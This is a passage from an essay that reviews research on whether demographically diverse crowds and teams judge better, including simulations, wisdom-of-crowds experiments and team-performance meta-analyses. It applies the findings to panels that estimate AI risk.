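Suppose that B works either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and an agent is 70 percent confident that it is the better drug. If B works once, the agent's confidence rises to

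(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.78.

If B instead fails three times in a row, the agent's confidence in it falls to 41 percent and the agent stops trying it. So a run of bad luck can make a whole community permanently abandon the better drug.

Wu divides the agents into two groups. Marginalised agents learn from everyone's results, while dominant agents ignore results from marginalised agents. This represents a society in which powerful people don't listen to the less powerful, who still have to listen to them.

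Wu ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings. The marginalised group found the truth more often and faster than the dominant group. It also found the truth more often than a community in which everybody listened to everybody, except when the problem was very easy. When early tests of B happen to go badly, a community that shares everything gives up on it quickly. The dominant agents see fewer results, so they take longer to give up, and their further tests of B give the marginalised agents a chance to correct their own mistake. The community as a whole does worse, though, because the dominant group is more likely to settle on the wrong drug.

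All the agents in this model follow the same reasoning rule and differ only in whose evidence they use. So the model can explain why one group knows more than another, but not how anyone would gain a new perspective or heuristic. The better-informed group doesn't have to be oppressed, either. In *Those Who Know Better* (Wu 2023), industrial scientists gain a similar advantage by reading everyone else's results and keeping their own secret.

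The marginalised group's advantage also depends on access to the dominant group's evidence. Wu says that if the dominant group withholds it, the marginalised group may learn worse, since it is often smaller. Outsiders judging an AI company are often in this position because they can't see most of its internal test results. Kevin Zollman raises the wider problem of how to tell when a network model applies to a particular social system (Wu and Zollman, *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*).

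### Training and occupation

People also learn ways of thinking from their education and their work, both of which correlate with demographics. Most nurses are women, for instance, so adding women to a panel makes it more likely to include a nurse.

But this is an inefficient way to find one. Suppose that 3 percent of the women in a country are nurses, and 0.4 percent of the men. A panel that adds ten women at random has a 26 percent chance of getting at least one nurse, compared with 4 percent if it adds ten men. Even though women are more than seven times as likely to be nurses, the panel that adds women will probably still end up without one, so a panel that wants a nurse should recruit by occupation.

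Jeong agrees that a group can diversify its members' disciplines and methods directly, whatever their demographics, but says that other things, such as assumptions people hold because of their gender, can be reached only through demographics. If so, demographic selection helps most when the useful way of thinking isn't tied to a degree or job title.

Some experiences that shape thinking don't follow demographic lines. Milanovich's examples are people who work overnight and people who rely on public transport. Night workers in Seattle and in Kansas City deal with the same inverted sleep and lack of open coffee shops, even if they have different employers. Milanovich says that social locations and identity categories "only approximate one another", and more closely at some times and places than others. When Dorothy Smith wrote about a women's perspective in sociology in 1974, she was describing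 the effects of how Americans then divided work and home between the sexes, and the same phrase refers to something different now.

### What a demographic label leaves out

Al-Gharbi stresses that there is no single Black, gay or female experience. If there were, a research team would need only one member of each group. But al-Gharbi doesn't take variation within a group to mean that race is irrelevant to how people think, since conservatives also vary and "conservative" is still a meaningful label. Groups can differ on average even when the average doesn't describe every member. Al-Gharbi therefore wants research to include a range of people from each group.

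That is reasonable for a whole academic field, but a panel of twelve can't do it because it has room for only one or two people from most groups. Organisers may also be wrong about what a group thinks on average. Al-Gharbi notes that Black and Hispanic Americans tend to be more religious and socially conservative than white Americans, which some advocates of demographic diversity overlook.

Treating one member as a spokesperson for a social category is stereotyping, and it can damage the group's judgment. In *Hidden Figures*, Peters describes a study of 97 teams by van Dijk and colleagues. People expected women to do better on emotional tasks than on maths tasks, and men to do the reverse. When such expectations were inaccurate, teams gave too much influence to members they wrongly thought competent, and did worse. A panel that turns to its one Black member whenever race comes up, and to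 its engineers for everything else, risks the same mistake.

Page's warning about the Berkeley engineers also applies to expert panels, because panel members from under-represented groups have usually attended the same universities and worked for the same employers as the other members. The problem is worse given Narayan's point about education, because the people whose lives differ most from the experts' are the least likely to have the qualifications that get someone invited.

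Another of Wu's simulations suggests how a field might lose marginalised groups' ideas. Two communities of 100 agents searched for good solutions to a complex problem. In one, agents regularly copied the best solution among their neighbours. In the other, they copied a random neighbour whose solution was better than their own. The second community was slower but usually ended up with better solutions, because its members explored more approaches before settling on one. Wu suggests that a marginalised group's approach might look mediocre at first, because few resources have gone into it, but prove excellent once developed. A newcomer who adopts the field's standard approach during a PhD doesn't develop the alternative enough to learn how good it is.

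A panel's organisers can't see many of the identities that might matter. Peters calls sexual orientation, religion, politics and socio-economic status "invisible" diversity, and notes that people often conceal them on purpose. In one survey that Peters cites, about a third of physical scientists from sexual and gender minorities had considered leaving their jobs because of the climate at work. Al-Gharbi, by contrast, thinks people can often infer these traits from a brief meeting. Either way, a panel that looks varied may consist entirely of people from wealthy families. Organisers can ask about class on a form, but they have to think of asking, and people have to answer honestly.

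### The test for a proxy

Steps 2 and 3, applied to a single demographic trait, give a test with two conditions:

1. The trait predicts a way of thinking.
2. That way of thinking matters to the task.

Page accepts both. In an interview with Henry Farrell, Page says that identity diversity can produce benefits when it correlates with cognitive diversity, and gives chopping wood as a task where cognitive diversity makes no difference. If one person can fell ten trees an hour and another can fell eight, together they fell eighteen, however they think. Kim points out that anyone who selects by identity therefore has to answer two questions, namely which differences in thinking would help and which identities go with them. (A demographic mix may also change how a group discusses a problem when nobody thinks differently, but then it isn't working as a proxy.)

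Wylie describes how archaeology changed when women first made up more than 20 percent of new cohorts in the field. A new body of research on gender in past societies appeared, mostly because of women, and it challenged sexist assumptions in virtually every active area of archaeology. Women were more likely than men to ask about gender, and their questions mattered because earlier archaeologists had neglected the topic. Nearly half of the people at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any connection with feminism, so the effect didn't depend on everybody having achieved a feminist standpoint. The link between the researchers' gender and their questions was unusually direct, though, because the neglected topic was gender itself.

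Peters describes an experiment in which Phillips and Loyd told students that they would work in teams of three to decide which company another company should buy. Some students learned that both teammates lived on their side of campus, and others that only one did. Many students expected people from their own side to share their view of the acquisition. Peters thinks that where a student lives has little or no effect on how they think, so this trait fails the first condition. The students relied on it anyway, which is a good reason to check whether a trait predicts people's judgments before using it to choose a panel.

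## Do demographically mixed crowds make more accurate estimates?

The simplest way to use a group's judgment is to ask each member separately for a number and take the average. *The value of maintaining diversity when selecting experts* (Baars, 2021) retells the best-known example. Francis Galton collected 787 guesses about the weight of an ox from visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth, and their median was within 1 percent of the right answer. Psychologists call this effect the wisdom of crowds, and it can occur in very small groups. In an experiment cited in *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* (Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues, 2024), averaging one person's estimate with those of two others reduced the error by about 30 percent.

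A demographic mix can make a crowd's averaged estimate more accurate only if people from different groups make different errors, which then cancel. The crowd's members never talk to each other, so the mix can't help by making their discussion longer or more careful. Averaged estimates are therefore a fairly clean test of step 2, the claim that including more demographic groups brings in different ways of thinking.

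### De Oliveira and Nisbett's test

De Oliveira and Nisbett (2018) did the main work on this question. In *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, they used simulations and seven survey studies to find out when a small mixed crowd makes more accurate estimates than a small uniform one.

The surveys recorded people's social characteristics and asked them to make numerical judgments in nine tasks. *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), a University of Michigan press release about the paper, lists some of the tasks. Participants predicted the points in a football game between rivals, the votes for presidential candidates, other people's opinions on political statements, and the ratings of two dozen books.

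De Oliveira and Nisbett then formed crowds of eight randomly selected participants and averaged each crowd's answers. Baars explains that they looked at one trait at a time. A mixed crowd had four people from each of two groups, for example four women and four men, while all eight members of a uniform crowd came from the same group.

The mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate, but usually by a very small margin, because people within a group disagreed with each other more than the groups did on average. In the press release, de Oliveira says that "not all women think alike, not all liberals think alike".

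Mixing the groups helped little, even on several tasks that should have favoured the mixed crowd. De Oliveira and Nisbett compared the predictions of Ohio State and Michigan fans about a game between the two teams, and those of liberals and conservatives about a primary election. If identity biases people's estimates anywhere, it should do so when they predict how their own side will perform.

The study does leave some room for larger effects. De Oliveira and Nisbett claim only that the connection between social traits and judgments is often weak. A crowd mixed on gender, class and nationality at once might do better than one mixed on a single trait. Nisbett has also argued that people from different cultures reason in different ways, so a crowd drawn from several continents might vary more than one whose members all follow American politics and sport.

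Baars ran a similar test on 162 people for a bachelor's thesis. Choosing people from different demographic groups didn't significantly reduce the correlation between their estimates. Selecting the best past estimators while keeping a demographic mix did no better than selecting on past performance alone. With so few participants, the test could have missed a small benefit, but its results agree with the larger study's.

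### Three conditions, with numbers

De Oliveira and Nisbett conclude that a small mixed crowd can outperform a uniform one only under three conditions:

- Social identity predicts people's judgments.
- Its effect on their judgments is at least moderate in size.
- The average estimates of the groups *bracket* the truth, meaning that one group is too low on average and the other too high.

A simple model shows why these matter. Suppose each person's estimate is the truth, plus a bias that everyone in their group shares, plus an individual error. The individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, which serves as the unit for everything else. When ten people average their estimates, their individual errors partly cancel and contribute 1/10 to the expected squared error. The biases contribute the square of their average:

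**expected squared error = (average bias)² + 1/10**

The table compares a crowd of ten people from one randomly chosen group with a crowd of five people from each of the two groups.

| How the two groups err on average | One-group crowd | Balanced crowd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 too low and 0.1 too high | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 too low and 0.4 too high | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 too high and 1.1 too high | 1.11 | 1.10 |
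| 0.1 too low and 0.9 too high | 0.51 | 0.26 |

In the first row, the groups bracket the truth perfectly, but their biases are so small that mixing them helps only about as much as adding an eleventh person from the same group.

The second row has larger biases, and mixing cuts the error by more than half. Adding more people from the same group could never cut it that much, because their individual errors would average out but their shared bias would still leave a squared error of 0.16.

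In every row, the balanced crowd's advantage is the square of half the gap between the groups. The gap is 0.2 in the first row, which gives 0.1² = 0.01, and 0.8 in the second, which gives 0.4² = 0.16. Because a gap four times as large gives sixteen times the advantage, the effect of identity has to be at least moderate for balancing the crowd to help much. Researchers often report such gaps as the share of variance explained, which is how much of the spread in people's answers a trait accounts for. If the two groups are equally large, a gap of 0.2 explains about 1 percent of the variance and a gap of 0.8 explains about 14 percent.

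In the third row, both groups have a bias of about 1. The gap between them and the benefit of mixing, 0.01, are the same as in the first row, but the benefit is now tiny compared with the remaining error. If you knew which group had the smaller bias, you would do better to use only its members, since their expected squared error is 0.91, compared with 1.10 for the balanced crowd.

The last row shows that bracketing doesn't guarantee that a mixed crowd will beat both groups. The groups fall on opposite sides of the truth, but the one that is only 0.1 too low would have an error of 0.11 alone, and adding people from the other group raises the error to 0.26. A balanced crowd beats both groups only if the larger bias is less than three times the smaller one.

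The size of the crowd also matters. With a thousand people instead of ten, individual errors add only 0.001 to the expected squared error. In the first row, the expected squared error is then 0.011 for the one-group crowd and 0.001 for the balanced crowd. The first is eleven times as large, although the difference is still only 0.01. If an organisation wants the most accurate average, it should therefore worry more about leaving a group out when it surveys thousands of people than when it averages the estimates of a ten-person panel.

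Political judgments sometimes meet all three conditions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* reports on research by Martel and colleagues into whether ordinary people can identify misinformation. Democrats and Republicans are both more likely to flag content from the other side as misleading, so their biases largely cancel in a politically balanced crowd. Such crowds rate the quality of news sources much as professional fact-checkers do. But party membership is an unusual social trait because people choose a party largely for its views. This result is a good reason to balance a crowd by politics when it judges a partisan question, but it is little evidence for or against balancing one by age or race.

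### Most people expect more

Before publishing their paper, de Oliveira and Nisbett also tested whether people overestimate the benefits of a mixed crowd, and presented the results in a poster, *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*. They asked about three of their earlier tasks: predicting candidates' votes in the Ohio primary, the points in the football game, and the share of people at a festival who would go to a female folk show. They asked 201 participants about each of the first two tasks and 64 about the third.

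Most participants expected the mixed crowd to be more accurate (58 percent for politics, 56 percent for football and 84 percent for the festival). Only 18, 17 and 10 percent correctly expected the two kinds of crowd to do about equally well.

Participants also guessed how each group had answered, for example what liberals and conservatives had predicted for Ted Cruz. They exaggerated how much identity affected the predictions. De Oliveira and Nisbett then treated these guesses as real estimates and averaged them in crowds of 36, or 16 for the festival, to test whether mixed crowds would have done better if the guesses had been right.

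Even in this imaginary world, mixing didn't help with politics or football. For Cruz's vote, the error was 28.87 for mixed crowds and 28.85 for uniform ones. The imagined groups disagreed, but both must have been wrong in much the same direction, as in the third row of the table above. Mixing helped only with the festival question, where it reduced the error by about a quarter, from 8.39 to 6.37.

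So people overestimated how much identity affected judgments, and they wrongly assumed that any disagreement between groups would make the average more accurate. The second mistake is also easy to make about AI risk, when a survey finds that two groups disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Crowds that mix ways of thinking

Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, got much larger gains by changing how people thought than demographic mixing produced. The weak results for demographic mixing are more informative because another method worked.

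Keck and Tang randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told the first group to rely on intuition and avoid conscious reasoning, and gave them only a few seconds per question. They told the second to think carefully about their reasons and ignore their first impressions, with no time limit. The third got no instructions about how to think. Keck and Tang then averaged the answers of randomly formed crowds. Some crowds came from a single group, and others were half from the intuitive group and half from the analytical one.

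In the first experiment, 152 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events. In the second, 98 people gave probabilities for the results of 48 matches at the 2018 football World Cup, and Keck and Tang compared these with those implied by betting odds. In the third, 3,695 people each estimated one person's weight from a photograph. The table shows the average error of the largest crowds in each experiment.

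| Task | Crowd size | Analytical | Intuitive | No instructions | Half and half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates (years) | 48 | 87.7 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
| Match results (percentage points) | 31 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| Body weight (pounds) | 30 | 27.2 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

In all three experiments, the error of the half-and-half crowds was about a third lower than that of crowds without instructions. The benefit was smaller in small crowds. With ten people guessing dates, for example, the reduction was 18 percent. The benefit was also smaller when Keck and Tang scored the football forecasts against the actual results instead of the betting odds. On the Brier score, a measure of error for probabilities, the half-and-half crowds got 0.69 and the other crowds got between 0.75 and 0.78.

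The mixed crowds did better because their members' errors were less alike. In the football experiment, the errors of two people from the same condition correlated at 0.79 or higher, while those of an intuitive and an analytical judge correlated at 0.41.

The body-weight experiment shows that a crowd can gain from less accurate members. On average, intuitive judges erred by about 8 pounds more than analytical ones, but replacing half of an analytical crowd with them still reduced the crowd's error by about 7 pounds. Keck and Tang warn that this won't always work. On a problem in formal logic, intuitive answers might be so bad that adding them makes the average worse.

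Keck and Tang suggest that demographic mixing did less in de Oliveira and Nisbett's experiments because demographic differences often don't come with differences in cognition, whereas Keck and Tang directly changed how people thought. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, since nobody compared the two kinds of mixing on the same questions. Keck and Tang also didn't observe which rules or information their participants used.

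Random assignment to the conditions gave the two sets of judges similar backgrounds on average. An organiser could get this kind of diversity from an existing panel by asking half its members to answer quickly and the other half to write down their reasons first.

One person may even be able to provide some of the benefit of diversity. Montgomery (2024), in *Leveraging Diversity to Improve the Wisdom of the Crowd*, asked people in two different ways to find US states or African countries on a map made of tiles. Combining their answers to both versions made the crowd's estimate more accurate.

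Other researchers have mixed crowds by personality or by role. Baars describes an experiment in which Jain and colleagues gave people a personality test and found that averaging the predictions of two people with different personalities was more accurate than averaging those of two similar people. For *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems*, Aminpour and colleagues (2021) asked people involved in a fishery how they thought it worked, and combined their answers into models. Models that drew on several types of stakeholder were better than those that drew on only one. People who fish for a living and people who manage the fishery see different parts of it, so their role is closely connected to what they know. A demographic trait needs this kind of link to work as a proxy.

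### Twins and candy jars

Research on twins suggests that a crowd may need little variety. Barneron and colleagues showed 602 Israeli twins photographs of nine jars and asked how many candies each jar contained. The twins averaged about 12 years old in the first of two studies and about 16 in the second. They answered separately, and the researchers then averaged the guesses of every possible pair, whether twins from the same family or unrelated participants.

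Among identical twins, unrelated pairs were more accurate than pairs from the same family by 0.11 standard deviations in both studies. Their two estimates also fell on opposite sides of the true number more often. The effect is small, and the two studies included only 138 identical twins in total.

Among fraternal twins, who share on average half of their genetic variance, unrelated pairs did not reliably do better than twin pairs. Among same-sex twins, unrelated pairs did 0.06 standard deviations better in the first study and 0.09 worse in the second. Among brother-and-sister twins, unrelated pairs did 0.02 worse in both studies.

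The comparison between identical and fraternal twins, which isolates the effect of genes, was statistically significant only in the second study, though Barneron and colleagues present their results as evidence that genetic diversity makes crowds wiser. The result for fraternal twins is more useful here because same-sex fraternal twins share their age, sex and parents, and usually their class, ethnicity and religion. If social background made people err in similar ways on this task, replacing one twin with a stranger should have made the pair's average more accurate. It didn't do so reliably, because the twins' errors already differed enough.

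Demographic similarity alone doesn't make people's errors similar. But background might matter more to estimates about AI than to counts of candies, which have little to do with politics.

### Forecasts about AI

When a demographically mixed panel estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe, its organisers can see how much the groups' estimates differ. But they can't check whether those estimates fall on opposite sides of the true probability, because nobody knows what it is.

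Suppose one group's average estimate is 8 percent and another's is 12 percent, so a large panel with equal numbers from each averages 10 percent. If the true probability is 10 percent, mixing the groups removes the error. If it is 1 percent, the panel is off by 9 points, while the first group alone would be off by 7. If it is 30 percent, the second group alone would be closer than the panel. The survey results are the same in all three cases, so they can't show whether mixing the groups made the estimate more accurate.

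When we don't know which group is closer to the truth, mixing them is still sensible, because on average the mix is more accurate than a group picked at random. The improvement may be small, though. If the true probability is 1 percent, the two groups' squared errors are 49 and 121, which average 85, and the mixed panel's is 81. Both groups share almost all of this error, so no mix of them can remove it.

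Montgomery says that people should rely on the wisdom of crowds only where they can evaluate its accuracy, now or later. Where they can't, Montgomery recommends other methods, such as cultural consensus theory, which is used to find the beliefs a group shares. By that standard, the average of a panel's estimates of the chance of extinction shows what the panel thinks, but we should be careful about calling it accurate.

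Organisers can at least check whether groups tend to err in opposite directions (bracketing) on smaller forecasts, such as when companies will release certain models. If the groups do, that is some reason to mix them for larger forecasts, such as the chance of catastrophe. But a group that expects models too early might either overestimate or underestimate that chance, so the biases may not carry over.

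Asking the same panel to think in different ways is easier, but it has a similar problem. Keck and Tang say that intuition draws mostly on what people have learned from direct experience. People have seen many human bodies and football matches, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. An intuitive estimate of its probability might contain information that careful reasoning misses, or might only add noise.

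## When do demographically mixed groups solve problems better?

Unlike people in a crowd whose judgments are averaged, the members of a panel talk to each other before they decide. This gives a demographic mix more ways to help or harm the decision. Members can supply missing facts or catch each other's mistakes, but they may also distrust each other, form camps or keep quiet.

Most of the evidence comes from workplaces, where researchers measure how diverse a team is and how well it performs. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 effects from 615 reports. They searched in 13 languages and fixed their plan of analysis before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose a method based on the results it gave.

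They sorted diversity into three kinds. Demographic diversity covers traits such as gender, age, ethnicity and nationality. Cognitive diversity covers education, values, personality and intelligence. Job-related diversity covers people's role in the organisation and how long they have worked there.

| Kind of diversity | Number of effects | Average correlation with performance | Range containing about 80 percent of true correlations |
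| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic | 1,105 | .014 | −.178 to .205 |
| Cognitive | 747 | .020 | −.171 to .212 |
| Job-related | 786 | .042 | −.150 to .233 |

### How small these correlations are

A correlation of 0 would mean that diversity and performance have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 would mean that performance rises in a straight line as diversity increases. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, so demographic diversity explains about 0.02 percent of the variance in team performance, cognitive diversity about 0.04 percent and job-related diversity about 0.18 percent.

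A team's diversity barely predicts its performance. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a team that is more demographically diverse than the median team has a 50.4 percent chance of also performing better than the median team. For job-related diversity, which has the strongest link to performance, the chance is 51.3 percent.

Wallrich and colleagues decided in advance to treat any correlation below .1 as too small to matter, and all three averages were reliably below that. They acknowledge that the threshold is a judgment call, but even a correlation of .1 would raise the chance in the example to only 53 percent.

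The last column of the table estimates how much the true correlation varies between settings, after allowing for chance in small samples. Across the estimated range for demographic diversity, a more diverse team's chance of beating the median runs from 44 to 57 percent. For example, one study of US federal agencies linked ethnic diversity to better performance and another linked it to worse performance. Demographic diversity therefore seems to help in some settings and hurt in others, and the average is close to zero because these effects roughly cancel.

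### What the meta-analysis measured

At first sight, these results look worse for step 1, the claim that cognitively diverse groups judge better, than for step 2. Cognitive diversity did hardly any better than demographic diversity, so it might not matter much whether demographic diversity brings cognitive diversity.

But "cognitive" means something different here than it does for Page. About 60 percent of the effects in that category concern people's level of education or the subject of their degree. People with different levels of education can approach problems in the same way, while two economists with the same degree can differ because one thinks in equations and the other in historical cases. The result is therefore weak evidence about perspectives and heuristics.

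The demographic results also mostly concern gender and age, which account for 38 percent and 35 percent of the effects. Race and ethnicity account for only 9 percent, or about 100 effects. The categories don't include social class, although many people who want more inclusive judgments of AI risk care about it.

Top management teams supplied 43 percent of the data. Their members have usually spent decades being selected and promoted by similar organisations, so they may resemble Page's engineers who all went to Berkeley. Researchers also often judged these teams by the whole firm's financial results, which depend on interest rates, competitors and much else. Across all kinds of diversity, the average correlation with performance was .011 when studies used firm-level financial results and .033 when they used other outcomes.

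The results also depended somewhat on how researchers measured performance. Many asked team members or supervisors to rate the team. When Wallrich and colleagues kept only objective measures, such as a sports team's winning percentage, the correlation with performance rose to .025 for demographic diversity and fell to .025 for job-related diversity. Neither change was statistically significant, but the correlations for all three kinds of diversity were then nearly the same. The apparent advantage of job-related diversity may therefore partly reflect what people believe about diverse teams.

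Some other problems could push the estimates in either direction:

- **Missing results.** Significant negative correlations for demographic diversity appeared in print only about a third as often as expected. The true average may therefore be even lower than .014.
- **Cause and effect.** Nearly all the data are correlational. A successful firm may find it easier to recruit widely, which would create a correlation even if diversity did nothing.
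- **Curved relationships.** A correlation assumes that each extra unit of diversity has the same effect. If moderate diversity helps and extreme diversity hurts, the average could be near zero while the right amount still matters. Of the 534 English-language reports, 33 tested for a curve, and only one of those correctly tested whether the effect really turned from positive to negative.

Because of these gaps, there could be benefits that the averages don't show. But it's unlikely that adding demographic groups generally makes teams perform substantially better, because some sign of that should have appeared in more than a thousand effects.

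### Complexity, creativity and power

If demographic groups bring different ways of thinking, mixing them should help most on difficult and creative tasks. Wallrich and colleagues tested this by looking for conditions that strengthen or weaken the link between diversity and performance. The last column shows how much of the variation between effects each condition explains, with all three kinds of diversity combined.

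| Condition | What happened to the link with performance | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More complex task | More positive for cognitive and job-related diversity, no clear change for demographic | 0.00% |
| Creative or innovative outcome | .056, compared with .020 for other outcomes, but no difference for demographic diversity | Not reported |
| More collectivist country | More negative for cognitive diversity | 0.20% |
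| Country with greater power distance | More negative overall and for demographic diversity | 0.59% |

Collectivism here means putting the group's cohesion ahead of the individual. Power distance is how much people in a country accept that some have far more power than others.

Wallrich and colleagues counted a moderator as important only if it explained at least 5 percent of the variation, and all four explained much less. Even on creative tasks, the average correlation between diversity and performance was well below .1.

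The pattern is still relevant to step 2. Cognitive and job-related diversity were slightly more useful when tasks were complex, as Page's theory predicts, but demographic diversity showed no detectable increase. The same was true of creative tasks. If mixing genders and ages helped mainly by adding heuristics, demographic diversity should also have been more useful on these tasks.

This isn't a decisive test, because the measure of complexity was rough. Wallrich and colleagues coded a task as complex if it required a lot of education or professional expertise, which put professional sports teams in the top category. Football is difficult, but a player's skill may matter more to the team than an unusual perspective on the game.

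In a 2010 meta-analysis that Wallrich and colleagues summarise, Stahl and colleagues found a correlation of .16 between cultural diversity and creativity, but no significant link between cultural diversity and performance in general. Culture may be a better proxy for ways of thinking than gender or age, since people from different countries have often had different schooling and know different things. Wallrich and colleagues likewise found a tiny positive correlation for nationality, and none for race or ethnicity.

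The result for power distance suggests that a group's performance depends on whether its members can speak up, as well as on whether they have new ideas. A junior employee who sees a flaw in a plan can't improve it if only the boss is allowed to speak. But Wallrich and colleagues added this moderator after finding that few studies reported how teams divided authority, so they used each country's culture as a proxy for how its teams worked.

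### What happens to information in a group

Psychologists have long explained the mixed results by saying that diversity sets off two opposing processes. The first is *social categorization*, in which members sort each other into "us" and "them". The second is *information elaboration*, in which they exchange, discuss and combine what they know.

Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2019) break information elaboration into three steps in *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*. They illustrate the steps with a team improving software that reads websites aloud. One member has a visual impairment and has run into a problem the others don't know about.

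1. **Communication.** The member describes the problem.
2. **Integration.** Each of the others works out what it means in light of what they already know. A technical expert, for instance, thinks of a way to redesign the software.
3. **Iteration.** They share these new ideas, and everybody considers them in turn.

Any step can fail. The member may keep quiet because the person who designed the software is in the room, or the others may ignore what the member says because they don't take the speaker seriously. In either case, the team has the knowledge it needs but doesn't benefit from it.

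A demographically mixed group could contain more ways of thinking and still do no better if social categorization stops its members from using them. In *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (2025), Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues call this the central idea of the categorization-elaboration model, which has guided much of the research since 2004.

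The best tests of the model have not supported its hopeful prediction, that diversity leads teams to share and discuss more information. In *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 effects from 38,304 teams. They found more social categorization in demographically diverse teams, but no support for a link between demographic diversity and information elaboration.

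In *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor used 218 studies of 37,192 teams to test whether diversity triggers a helpful and a harmful process that cancel each other out. They looked at gender, age and ethnicity, as well as education, function and experience. If the two processes cancel out, diversity should increase both, but it increased neither. The only significant effect was that ethnic diversity went with slightly less information elaboration (−.07). This result came from just seven studies and was no longer statistically significant when Reineke and colleagues analysed the relationship separately.

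Traylor and colleagues found more social categorization in diverse teams, but Reineke and colleagues did not. Neither meta-analysis found evidence that demographic diversity improves the exchange of information.

How a team handles its members' knowledge seems to matter, and it predicts performance far better than who the members are. In the data of Reineke and colleagues, teams with more information elaboration performed better, with correlations of .34 for ratings of performance and .27 for objective measures. Teams with more social categorization had much less elaboration (−.58). These correlations are many times larger than any found for diversity itself. The influence may also run the other way, since a team that is already doing well may find it easier to talk.

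The measurements may be unreliable. Many studies asked team members to rate their own communication, and friendly, uniform teams may rate themselves highly because they agree quickly. Reinert and colleagues reviewed 172 studies and concluded that researchers' concepts and measures often didn't match the theory they were meant to test. Most studies also measured teams at a single point instead of following them over time.

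### Can a mixed group think harder without thinking differently?

Steel and colleagues describe two ways in which a demographic mix could help a group even if step 2 is false.

In the first, which Kim describes, people prepare more carefully because they expect disagreement. In a uniform group, they might assume that everyone else already knows what they know.

A second explanation is conformity. People tend to trust those who resemble them and to want their agreement, so they may accept a similar person's claim without checking it or keep an objection to themselves. Having outsiders in the group weakens both habits, even among the insiders.

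Three well-known experiments provide much of the evidence for these two processes.

In a 2006 study, the psychologist Samuel Sommers had mock juries, either all white or racially mixed, deliberate on the trial of a Black defendant. The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information. Black jurors' contributions explain only part of the difference, because white jurors also cited more facts of the case and made fewer errors in mixed juries than in all-white ones. White jurors in mixed juries were more lenient towards the defendant even before the discussion began.

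That last result fits the idea that a mixed group changes how people prepare. But race was relevant to the trial, and half the juries had answered questions about racism beforehand. White jurors may have taken more care because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. It is less obvious why a mixed panel would make anyone read a report on AI safeguards more carefully.

In a 2009 experiment, Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale gave members of fraternities and sororities a murder mystery to solve. Everyone first read the case and picked a suspect. Three people from the same house then talked for five minutes before a fourth person joined them, either from their own house or from another. The researchers also varied whether none, one or two of the three already agreed with the newcomer.

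Groups joined by an outsider found the culprit more often than groups joined by an insider in all three conditions. They succeeded about 60 percent of the time, roughly double the rate of the insider groups. But the groups with an outsider were less confident in their answers and thought their discussions had gone less well.

Adding an outsider helped more when one or two members of the original group shared the outsider's opinion. Phillips and colleagues suggest that these insiders do much of the extra thinking, because they are uncomfortable siding with a stranger against their friends and so look harder at the reasons for the disagreement.

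Which fraternity someone belongs to probably has little to do with how they solve murders, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that a social difference can help even without a difference in how people think. But because belonging to different fraternities was enough, it isn't evidence for mixing people by gender, race or class in particular.

**Trading markets.** In 2014, Sheen Levine and colleagues randomly assigned people in Southeast Asia and North America to ethnically mixed or uniform groups. Each group briefly sat in a room together, so its members could see who they would trade with. They then traded assets on computers, without seeing or talking to each other. Everyone had the information needed to work out what the assets were worth, and the researchers had already tested how accurately each person could do this alone.

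Prices in the mixed markets were 58 percent closer to the true values, and the markets were less prone to bubbles. Individual pricing skill didn't explain the difference. Levine and colleagues think that traders in uniform markets put too much faith in each other. When another trader like them paid a high price, they took the price as a sign that the asset was worth more and ignored their own calculation. In terms of information elaboration, they failed to integrate the information they had.

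Equal skill doesn't quite rule out different ways of thinking, though. Working alone, agents A and B on the eight-position ring had the same average score but got stuck in different places. Traders from different ethnic groups could likewise have been equally accurate while making different mistakes. Random assignment to markets doesn't rule this out, because ethnically mixed markets would still have combined those different mistakes.

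None of these experiments involved AI, and none lasted longer than about one session. Steel and colleagues say research of this kind makes up a relatively small part of the literature on diversity, so it was unclear in 2019 how well the results would replicate. They knew of no study that had tested either explanation in scientific teams. In the meta-analysis by Wallrich and colleagues, the results of the few experiments didn't differ significantly from the tiny correlations in the rest of the data.

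Steel and colleagues point out that the benefits these explanations describe may depend on people stereotyping each other, or on giving outsiders less credit than they deserve. A woman on a mostly male panel might improve its work because the men expect her to disagree, whatever she thinks. The benefit might also fade as people get to know each other and the stereotypes weaken. Organisers who spend the first day of a panel building trust could therefore remove part of the benefit of having a mixed group.

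Peters adds that noticing differences can do harm, especially if they were previously invisible. Scientists who learn about all their colleagues' religious and political views may work less well together than those who don't. So expecting disagreement can lead people to check a claim more carefully or to dismiss it.

### The share of women

Research on collective intelligence gives a different reason to expect benefits from one demographic trait. *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams* describes collective intelligence as a group's general ability to work together across many types of task, similar to how an intelligent person tends to do well on many types of test.

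A 2010 paper by Anita Woolley and colleagues made the idea famous. They gave a range of tasks to 699 people working in groups of two to five, and found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A group's overall performance was only weakly related to its members' average intelligence. It was more closely associated with how well members read other people's emotions, how evenly they shared the conversation, and how many of them were women.

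In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged the claim that groups do better when they have more women or more even turn-taking. In three studies of 312 people, they found no support for it. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups.

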